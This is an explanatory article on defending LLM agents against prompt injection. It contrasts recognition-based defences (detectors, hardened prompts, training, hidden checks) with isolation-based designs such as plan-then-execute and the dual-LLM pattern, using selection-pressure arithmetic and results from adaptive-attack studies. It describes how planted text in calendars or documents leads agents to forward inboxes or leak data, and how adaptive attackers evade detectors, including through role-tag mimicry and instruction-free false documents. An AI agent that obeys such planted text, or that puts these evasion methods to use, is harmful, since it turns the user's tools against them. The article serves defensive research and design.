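# Recognition-based and isolation-based defences against prompt injection as selection pressures on attacks

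## What are recognition and isolation defences, and what is a selection pressure?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or a calendar entry, and the model acts on that text as if its user had written it. The name dates from 2022. The attack has become more dangerous since then because developers now build agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a browser on a user's behalf. An agent that follows planted text can send, delete or pay for things. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, still called the problem unsolved in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

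Engineers defend agents against prompt injection in two broad ways. Recognition-based defences aim to detect malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Isolation-based defences limit what outside text can affect, whatever the text says. Either kind stops some attacks and misses others. Attackers copy the attacks that succeed, so a defence also acts as a selection pressure, meaning that it influences what later attacks look like.

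### Why an agent obeys text its user did not write

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request go into a working memory called the context. Some agents also fetch documents from a database at this point, and some models reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. Unlike a conventional program, which has separate inputs for separate purposes, an agent keeps everything in the context, with labels such as "[SYSTEM]" and "[DATA]" between the pieces.

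The model processes the labels as more text. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, only a next token. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written, and it enters the same stream as the user's request.

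*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant needs two tool calls, first to read today's calendar and then to write an email to john.doe@company.com. Suppose one of today's entries is a meeting invitation from an outsider, and its description tells the assistant to forward the user's inbox to the outsider's address. The first call adds that instruction to the model's context along with the rest of the day's entries. When the model picks its next call, it may act on either the user's request or the outsider's instruction.

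Control flow is the sequence of actions the agent takes. Here, it should read the calendar and then write one email. Data flow is the movement of values between steps. The calendar entries go into the body of the email, and the boss's address goes from the user's request into the recipient field. The outsider's sentence should have stayed in the data flow, but the attack succeeds when that sentence changes the control flow and the assistant makes a call that nobody requested. A more limited attack could leave the control flow unchanged and falsify a meeting time in the email to the boss.

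### One test for two kinds of defence

A defence is recognition-based if its decision depends on the content of the untrusted text, so that replacing the text could change the decision from "blocked" to "allowed" with everything else held fixed. If no replacement text could do this, the defence is isolation-based.

A filter that scans calendar entries and deletes suspicious ones is recognition, clearly enough. For isolation, imagine that the assistant writes down both of its calls before it opens the calendar, and that ordinary software then runs those two calls and no others. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, text in the calendar can no longer add an action, though it can still alter the body of the email at will. (More elaborate designs give the planning and the reading to separate models.)

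This test groups defences differently from the usual classifications, which go by location. Location matters to whoever has to install a defence, but an attacker cares more about whether different words would have worked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish defences in the model, defences that involve the user and defences in the surrounding system, and they put both filters and isolation in the last group. Wang and colleagues' level for defences that act while the agent runs includes both designs that keep outside text away from the planning and checks in which a second model judges whether a proposed action fits the user's task.

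Some defences are harder to classify. Many developers put delimiters around untrusted text, for example a pair of tags that mark a calendar entry as data. This resembles isolation because software inserts the tags without looking at the entry. But the tags don't block anything, since the model still reads the entry and chooses the next call. Wang and colleagues note that untrusted text can mimic trusted text despite delimiters. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces this to the model's internals. It uses probes that detect whom the model internally treats as the speaker, built from identical passages of web text wrapped in five different role tags so that only the tags varied. When injected text imitates a role, the model internally represents it as having that role and gives it the role's authority. The cues include style, position in the context, and a bare declaration that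 what follows is the user's text. The attacker controls all of these, so delimiters are a recognition-based defence.

Training a model to rank instructions is also a recognition defence. The developer teaches the model to put the operator's and the user's instructions above anything that arrives through a tool. To apply this rule, the model has to work out from the tokens what counts as an instruction and whose it is, so the defence depends on content even though the rule seems indifferent to it. Training makes the model more likely to get this right but doesn't guarantee it. David C groups such training with detection and data marking, as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early measurement of this separation, tested nine models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism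 for it. Neither rewriting prompts nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) made a model separate the two reliably while remaining useful.

*ASIDE* (2025) is probably the hardest defence to classify, because it builds the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so a word has one internal form as an instruction and another as data. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by changing the wording, and the modified models scored better on separation even without safety training. But the model still computes its next call from the rotated text, and nothing outside the model limits what that call may be. An attack could therefore still succeed with one phrasing and fail with another, so ASIDE counts as recognition on this test.

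Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions combines isolation and recognition. The rule "ask before any email is sent" is isolation, because software applies it whatever the calendar contains. The person's decision is recognition, because it is a judgement based on what they see. If the approval screen shows a summary by the same model that read the planted sentence, the attacker could have influenced that summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also worry that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

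A format check counts as isolation even though it inspects the text, because the permitted values are fixed before the text arrives and nobody has to judge whether a value looks malicious. For example, software might accept the output of a model that has read untrusted content only if that output is a number. An attacker can perhaps get a false number through, but can't get an instruction through by rewording it.

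### Selection among attacks

A selection pressure is a condition under which some variants survive or spread more than others because of a trait they pass on. The idea comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1978: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Philosophers have found counterexamples and proposed repairs, but the basic idea applies fairly well to prompt injection. Attackers word the same request in many ways, wordings get copied, and some succeed more often than others.

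An attacker may copy an attack by keeping what worked and trying it on the next target. Search software can do the same without a person. Wang and colleagues counted 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025, and in 14 of them an algorithm searched for the attack text. Some of these algorithms breed a population of prompts and keep the fittest. Others adjust a single text step by step, which looks less like evolution, but *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that the same algebra covers natural selection and the step-by-step methods of machine learning. The injected text can also cause its own copying by making one agent pass it to others.

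The copies need not be exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that similarity between generations is enough, and this fits attackers, who edit the texts they reuse. But later attacks must resemble the ones that succeeded. If attackers discarded each successful text and started afresh, good wordings would never accumulate.

George Price's equation measures how strong the pressure is. In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, each variant has a trait value z and a fitness w, the relative number of descendants it leaves. Write W for the average fitness. Selection then changes the average value of the trait by

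Cov(w, z) / W

where Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference on average. Price meant his mathematics to apply "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general".

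The outsider's sentence could be worded in two ways. The blunt wording orders the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the inbox, and the polite one asks for the same thing as though it were routine preparation for the meeting. Suppose the two start out equally common, and a filter lets through 2% of the blunt texts and 20% of the polite ones (these figures are invented). Let z be 1 for polite and 0 for blunt, and let fitness, w, be the chance of getting through, assuming that attackers copy texts in proportion to their success. The average of w times z is 0.10, average fitness is 0.11 and the average of z is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.10 − 0.055 = 0.045. Dividing this by average fitness gives 0.41, so the polite wording goes from 50% of the attempts to 91% of the texts that get through. Counting gives the same result, since 10 blunt and 100 polite texts pass if there are 500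 of each. *The Price equation program* (2018) finds that, in the general two-type case, the change in a type's frequency equals the covariance of type and relative fitness.

If attackers write the next round of attacks in those proportions and the filter stays the same, 99% of the attacks that pass will use the polite wording. We have to assume the filter stays the same because the equation covers only one step. The equation also has a second term for changes that happen during copying, which is zero here because each copy keeps its wording. An attacker who studies the filter and deliberately writes something better adds to that term, so real attacks can improve faster than the covariance suggests. Critics have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank has also called it one, but replies that restating a quantity in another form can still be informative. Here the equation is only bookkeeping,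 and the pass rates have to come from experiments.

Experiments usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many measure it on *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. It launched with 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. Researchers have kept using it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings, and *StepGuard* (2026) runs it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks.

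An attack success rate depends on which attacks go into the test. If getting past the filter counts as success, the rate for the filter above is 11% with the original even mix of wordings and 18% with the mix that attackers would send after one round of copying, even though the filter is unchanged. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for this by sometimes counting a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds, which approximates an attacker who picks the best text for each target. An adaptive attack is one that someone revises in response to the particular defence it faces.

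If the defence ignores wording, two different outcomes are possible, and they are easily confused. The table gives the result for 500 blunt and 500 polite texts.

| Defence | Blunt texts that pass | Polite texts that pass | Total | Polite share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that judges wording | 10 | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| Wording-independent rule that lets a fifth through | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
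| Wording-independent rule that lets nothing through | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rule that lets a fifth of attacks through does worse than the filter in the short term, with 200 successful attacks compared with 110. But the covariance is zero, so an attacker who compares successful attacks with failed ones learns nothing about how to phrase the next attempt. Under the rule that lets nothing through, there are no successful attacks to compare. Average fitness is zero, so the formula is undefined because it divides by average fitness.

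The schedule assistant can show both outcomes. Suppose its two calls are fixed in advance and software pastes the calendar entries straight into the email. Neither wording can make the assistant forward the inbox, so both fail at that goal. Both wordings appear in John Doe's email, so they succeed equally at putting words in front of the boss. If a model tidies up the entries before they are sent, wording matters again, because the model may follow one phrasing and ignore another. Covariance also concerns one trait at a time. It can be zero for an injection's wording and well above zero for its goal, because this assistant will pass on a false meeting time but won't forward the inbox.

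## What do recognition defences reward, and how do they fare against attackers who adapt?

Rewording an injection can help it get past a recognition-based defence, because the defence's decision depends on the words. Several research groups have tested well-known recognition defences against attackers who could revise their texts for each one. Most of the defences failed, although most had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

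### Getting past the check and still working

The simplest recognition defence is a detector, a program that scores how suspicious a text looks. Text that scores below a threshold reaches the agent, and the detector blocks the rest. People usually leave the threshold where the developer set it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, tests off-the-shelf products at their default thresholds to match how people deploy them.

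Hardened prompts and training produce no separate score, but attackers can adapt to them in a similar way. The model has some probability of obeying any given text, and an attacker can search for texts that raise that probability.

Getting past a detector isn't enough, since the injection must then make the agent do something. *BASIS* (2026), which proposes a defence that reads signals from inside the model, treats these as two separate prediction problems. One is whether a text contains an injection, and the other is whether that injection would work on the model in question. An attack's fitness is therefore a product:

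fitness = chance of passing × chance of working once it has passed

Suppose an attacker has three texts (the figures are invented). A forceful one passes the detector 2% of the time and works in 60% of the cases where it passes, so its fitness is 1.2%. A very bland one passes 95% of the time but works in only 1% of those cases, which gives 0.95%. A businesslike one passes 40% of the time and works in 30% of those cases, which gives 12%, about ten times the fitness of either of the others. Without a detector, the forceful text would do best. A recognition defence therefore rewards text that looks ordinary enough to pass but is still forceful enough to influence the model. The earlier calculation with blunt and polite wordings left out how often a text works once it passes.

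### What the attackers had to work with

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller companies, presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The other two mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

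Their attackers had much feedback to work with. An automated search tried up to 800 texts in each AgentDojo scenario and received the agent's output after each one. If the defence was a detector, the search also received its verdict and confidence score. For defences that came with other benchmarks, the researchers trained an attack model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Over 500 people also took part in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they learned at the end whether the attack had worked. Nobody told them whether they faced a defence, or which one.

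This is more than many real attackers would have, since someone who plants text on a web page doesn't normally see the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. The assumption is reasonable for detectors that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. The human competitors broke every challenge without seeing confidence scores.

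None of the 12 was an isolation-based defence. Nasr and colleagues skipped designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. They added that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. The study is strong evidence about recognition, but it did not measure isolation.

The table gives their AgentDojo results. Each row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, except the row for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The fixed attack is a single template from the benchmark. The search column gives the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that worked, and the median covers only those scenarios.

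| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Hardened prompt | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Hardened prompt | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
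| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, and their attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time.

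### Hardened prompts

The easiest defence is to write better instructions for the model. Spotlighting adds delimiters and explains them in an instruction to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the request is the last thing in the context.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching can both look effective against fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues added Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, the fixed template's success rate fell from 5% to 1%. With prompt sandwiching, it fell to 4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither defence made much difference even to the fixed template, and the adaptive search beat both in at least 95% of scenarios. The search needed a median of 14 tries, compared with 13 when there was no defence. The human competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

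Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with these prompts and without them. If that is right, hardened prompts put very little selection pressure on the type of attack, because texts that already worked still work. Repeating the user's request gives it more weight, but this doesn't help much if the injected text looks like part of the same task.

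Nasr and colleagues' own figures for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, are somewhat more favourable to the defences than this verdict. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 69% with prompt sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. They expect a larger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this.

Hardened prompts look much better when the attacker doesn't adapt. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran command-line agents and planted a fixed set of attacks in files, terminal output and similar places. They tested defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they picked because agents did badly on them. Explicit warnings about injections cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Typed markers around each piece of outside text cut the rate by 32.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing the outside text cut it by only 16.3 points and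 made two of the models easier to attack.

The warnings' effect on ordinary work varied by model. Under attack, they helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complete far more of its tasks, while the completion rate of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, fell by 16.9 points. Adding a warning to the prompt therefore helps protect against people who reuse old attack texts, but its effect on ordinary work is hard to predict without testing the particular model.

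### Training

Training aims at the same result by changing the model. StruQ puts the developer's instructions and the outside data into separate marked fields, and trains the model to follow instructions only from the instruction field. Meta SecAlign uses preference training on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, to make the first kind more likely.

Nasr and colleagues' attack model succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried, though it only had to make the defended model print a set phrase in place of its answer. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%.

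The training did have some effect. The search needed a median of 14 tries to break Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 37 to break Meta SecAlign, a modified version of it. Needing two to three times as many tries is only a small obstacle if the attacker is a program.

Two studies from Pennsylvania State University show how much such results depend on the attacker. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs many defences on the same 13 datasets, which cover answering questions, summarising, finding passages in long documents and completing code. The attacker's goals included putting a phishing link or an advertisement into the answer. The study's adaptive attack rewrites a text according to how the defence responded to the last version. It succeeded 21% of the time against the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, while fixed attacks succeeded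 4% to 7% of the time. On its own, this result could suggest that training was holding up fairly well.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, then attacked the same model with a small language model they had trained for the purpose on only 100 examples from one of the 13 datasets. Across all 13, 87% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case. Training the attacking model on 300 examples from three datasets raised the single-attempt success rate to 99%.

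The attack model was small and not especially powerful. When trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it reached a success rate of only 5%, because successes were so rare at the start that it had almost nothing to learn from. Changes to the algorithm that helped it learn from rare successes raised the rate to 87%. The defence was the same in both cases, so the lower figure reflected a weak training method.

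One explanation for the weakness of training is that it covers too few kinds of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and also measured a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 points.

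Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image recognition, where researchers spent years training classifiers to resist doctored pictures. Training on a set of ready-made attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Generating new attacks during training, each optimised against the current model, was the approach that gave meaningful robustness, but it protected only against the range of attacks that the training process could generate.

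Developers have begun to do this for prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Red, a system from the same year in which an attack model and a defending model train against each other. This may well generalise better than the training behind StruQ and Meta SecAlign. It also lets the developer run many rounds of the arms race in-house before release.

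### Detectors

Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless texts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but Google has not published how it works. A detector is easy to add because the agent's own model doesn't have to change.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the four detectors, and in 71% against PIGuard. But the agent completed only 39% of its user tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% with no defence. Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many more innocent texts.

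The cost of false alarms is easy to underestimate, because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 documents, it will on average flag 0.99 malicious documents and 99.99 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

Anyone who checks the alarms by hand will go through about a hundred harmless documents for each attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

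If the detector blocks whatever it flags, false alarms can cause the user's tasks to fail. An agent that reads 20 harmless documents during a task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that errors are independent. A developer who finds this rate unacceptable will raise the threshold so that the detector flags less, which also makes it easier for attackers to evade.

At the other extreme, Attention Tracker, a detector that uses the model's internal attention patterns, let through only about 1% of adaptive attacks in tests by Geng and colleagues. But it flagged so many harmless texts that the average score on ordinary work fell from 74% to 15%. Scores stayed higher with Prompt Guard (66%) and PIGuard (72%), but adaptive attacks succeeded against them 92% and 79% of the time. Yin and colleagues compared seven defences and found none that both resisted their attack and kept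 the model useful.

Combining defences helps somewhat. When Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard in front of Meta SecAlign, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios, down from 96% against Meta SecAlign alone. If two detectors made independent errors, an attack with a 10% chance of getting past each would have a 1% chance of getting past both. But detectors that share a design and similar training data are likely to miss the same texts, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

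Detectors are more useful against attackers who don't adapt. Geng and colleagues tested a fixed attack on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. It succeeded 42% of the time with no defence, 22% with Prompt Guard and 15% with PIGuard. On a set of web pages with planted instructions, the two detectors cut the success rate from 37% to 2% and 0% respectively. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors worth having, as a limited part of a broader defence that stops unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

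A detector built for another purpose does less well. Nguyen and colleagues tried two general safety filters for chatbots, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on their command-line agents. The filters reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 58% to about 44%.

### Hidden checks

Some defences test how a model behaves when it reads suspicious text, and rely on the attacker not knowing the test. DataSentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it, so the system flags the text; otherwise it treats the text as safe.

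MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool outputs, since the second run didn't include the user's request, so MELON treats it as a sign of injection.

These checks count as recognition even though they don't directly classify a text as malicious or benign, because changing the text can change how the model behaves during the test.

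DataSentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues required their attack model both to get past the check and to switch the main model from its assigned task to another, for example from judging the mood of a text to spotting spam. The attack model got past the check in every case, and the main model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence.

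The attack model's progress during training looked a lot like selection. At first, nearly all of its attempts failed and scored equally badly. Later, a handful partly succeeded, and the attack model quickly refined those into a text that fitted the details of the defence. Its score rose more smoothly against the other defences.

MELON stopped the fixed template completely with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the adaptive search succeeded in 89% of scenarios. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues found that a search without any knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, while one with full knowledge of its design succeeded in 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but most of the successful attacks did not depend on knowing it.

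### How much of this is only persistence?

The two success rates in the table measure different things. The fixed attack uses one template per scenario, while the search succeeds in a scenario if any of up to 800 texts works. The number of tries alone could explain part of the gap between 5% and 96%.

The arithmetic of repeated tries is simple. If a text succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

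1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack variant succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a developer could truthfully advertise that the defence stops 99.9% of such attacks. But an attacker can repeat the attack, and the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 693 tries, 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and nearly 100% after 10,000. Sending 10,000 attempts by email costs very little.

The search did much better than blind repetition. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. Successful searches typically needed 38 to 110 tries. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, so feedback after each failure seems to have mattered more than the number of tries allowed.

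Real attempts are not independent, which can favour the defender. Yin and colleagues attacked GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, on AgentDojo and succeeded on 24% of single attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 94% of scenarios, but the measured figure was 38%. Evidently, almost any of the attack texts worked in some scenarios, while none worked in others.

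An attacker in that position gains more from trying a new kind of text than from repeating an old one. When Yin and colleagues trained their attack model on a wider range of tasks, the ten-attempt figure rose from 38% to 75%. The human competition also supports this, since a crowd brings many different ideas as well as many tries. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people together broke all of them, the search broke 69%, and the best individual who tried them all broke 75%.

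### Do newer models resist better?

Developers now train their main models to resist injection, and older attacks have largely stopped working on them. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say fixed attacks had stopped succeeding on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks by people are now failing too. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public arena where people compete to inject instructions into agents, and fewer than 1% of attacks from the arena succeed when researchers replay them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

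Kurakin and colleagues then asked whether a stronger attacker would do better. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The attacker was a group of AI agents that worked in parallel and shared notes, and they ran it against four versions of Gemini and several models with published weights. In its strongest configurations, the group could reliably trick even models that had looked robust in public tests such as the Gray Swan arena.

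Two features of the test make this result hard to apply to products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections Google puts around Gemini models, so a finished product might do better. They also chose mostly harmless attack goals, such as logging a health reading during a conversation about tutoring. A model might comply with such a request but refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger.

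Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals to test whether a model can separate its user's instructions from a stranger's. If the goal were harmful, a model that failed to separate them could still refuse because it recognised the requested action as harmful. Kurakin and colleagues also point out that an attacker might assemble a harmful result from steps that each look innocent.

Newer models are not consistently better at resisting prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably little resistance in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, three recent open-weight models that score well on general ability. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models with fixed attacks on command-line agents and found an average success rate of 19.6%. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The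 highest rate was 41.9%, against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test. General ability was only weakly related to resistance.

Better models also help attackers. Every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested was less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack. A model's resistance at release is therefore a poor guide to its resistance a year later, when attackers will have better models.

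### Injections that contain no instruction

Most recognition defences look for instructions where there should be only data. An attacker can evade these defences by leaving the instruction out. If an agent uses outside documents to answer a user's question, the attacker can plant a document that states a false answer and has the same form as the genuine documents around it.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a set of factual questions. With no defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. PIGuard didn't change that rate, and Prompt Guard reduced it to 74%. The tested version of Meta SecAlign reduced it to 58%, but also answered fewer questions correctly when there was no attack. Stopping such an attack requires determining which document is true, which can't be done from the wording alone.

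Attackers outside the laboratory seem to be moving in this direction. Geng and colleagues cite a 2026 observation by OpenAI that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories that give them a reason to act. A detector that sees such text without the surrounding context has little evidence that it is an attack. Attention Tracker was the only defence in the test that stopped nearly all of the false answers, but it scored zero on the same questions when there was no attack.

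## How do isolation defences work without judging the text?

An isolation-based defence limits what an agent can do if the model obeys a planted instruction, rather than trying to stop the model from obeying it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that damages the system or its surroundings. This applies to the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because a summary could contain a link that sends private data to an attacker when the user clicks it.

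Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard. An agent can meet it by excluding some kinds of task, and the designs differ mainly in which kinds they exclude.

The most direct way to apply the principle is to take tools away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a monitor, ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call. The monitor permanently withdraws the dangerous tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. An agent that only summarises emails can still do its job. But the schedule assistant has to read a calendar that outsiders can write in and then send an email, so it needs a design that lets it act after reading.

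### Five designs

The designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe range roughly from strict to permissive. In the strictest, the action selector, the model translates the user's request into one or more actions that the developer wrote in advance. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The model never sees the results of these actions, so outside text can't influence which ones it chooses. An action can still pass that text on to someone else. For example, if an action emails today's calendar entries to a colleague, the colleague receives whatever an outsider wrote in them. The design also gives up much of a language model's flexibility, since the developer has to foresee every request.

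In the map-reduce design, a model reads each piece of outside text separately and can return only a narrowly restricted answer. Suppose a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department. The agent gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and asks whether the file is an invoice. Software accepts only "yes" or "no", and the agent emails the files marked "yes". An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats the others. Similarly, a job applicant could plant an instruction that inflates the score of their own résumé, but couldn't use it to disqualify a rival.

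In the plan-then-execute design, the assistant writes down both of its calls before it opens the calendar. The model may see results as it fills in the calls, so outside text can influence any part of a call that the plan leaves open. The schedule plan leaves open only the body of the email, but other plans leave more open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that organises a user's files and commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A planted instruction could make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive using only the commands in its plan.

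The risk also depends on what carries out the plan. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) explain in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* that this may be a few lines of code or another agent that chooses its own tool calls within each step. Text that such an agent reads during a step can influence any call available to it in that step. The paper therefore recommends giving the agent only the tools for the current step, so that an agent adding up costs has a calculator but no access to email.

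The dual-model design uses a planner model, which receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables and gives the planner only the variable names. Outside text can therefore affect what the variables contain but not which calls the planner chooses.

Code-then-execute goes further by having the planner write a complete program, which can repeat steps and choose between them. Outside text can influence the values in the program. If the program branches on one of those values, the text can also influence which branch runs.

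This order ranks agents by how much they can do, which only roughly matches how risky they are. A dual-model agent can handle more varied tasks than a plan-then-execute agent, but untrusted data may influence less of each call, because an untrusted value can go only where the planner has put the variable name that stands for it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe context minimisation, which deals with injections in the user's own prompt, whether written by a malicious user or pasted in by an honest one. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words from the context before it writes a reply.

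### The schedule example, step by step

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed the dual-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Besides the two models, his design has a controller, ordinary software that runs the tools, stores their results and passes messages between the models.

In the schedule example, where an outsider's invitation asks for the user's inbox, the design works as follows.

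1. The controller gives the request to the planner. The planner writes a call to read today's calendar and asks for the result under the name $VAR1. The assistant hasn't opened the calendar yet, so the planted instruction can't have affected this call.
2. The controller reads the calendar and stores all the entries in $VAR1, including the invitation. It tells the planner only that the call has finished. The planted instruction is now in the controller's memory, and the planner's context contains nothing but the variable's name.
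3. The planner asks the quarantined model to format $VAR1 as a schedule. The controller replaces the name with the entries and sends them to the quarantined model, which reads the planted instruction and may well obey it. But this model has no tools and no copy of the inbox. Even if it writes out a perfectly formed command to forward the inbox, the controller treats the command as text.
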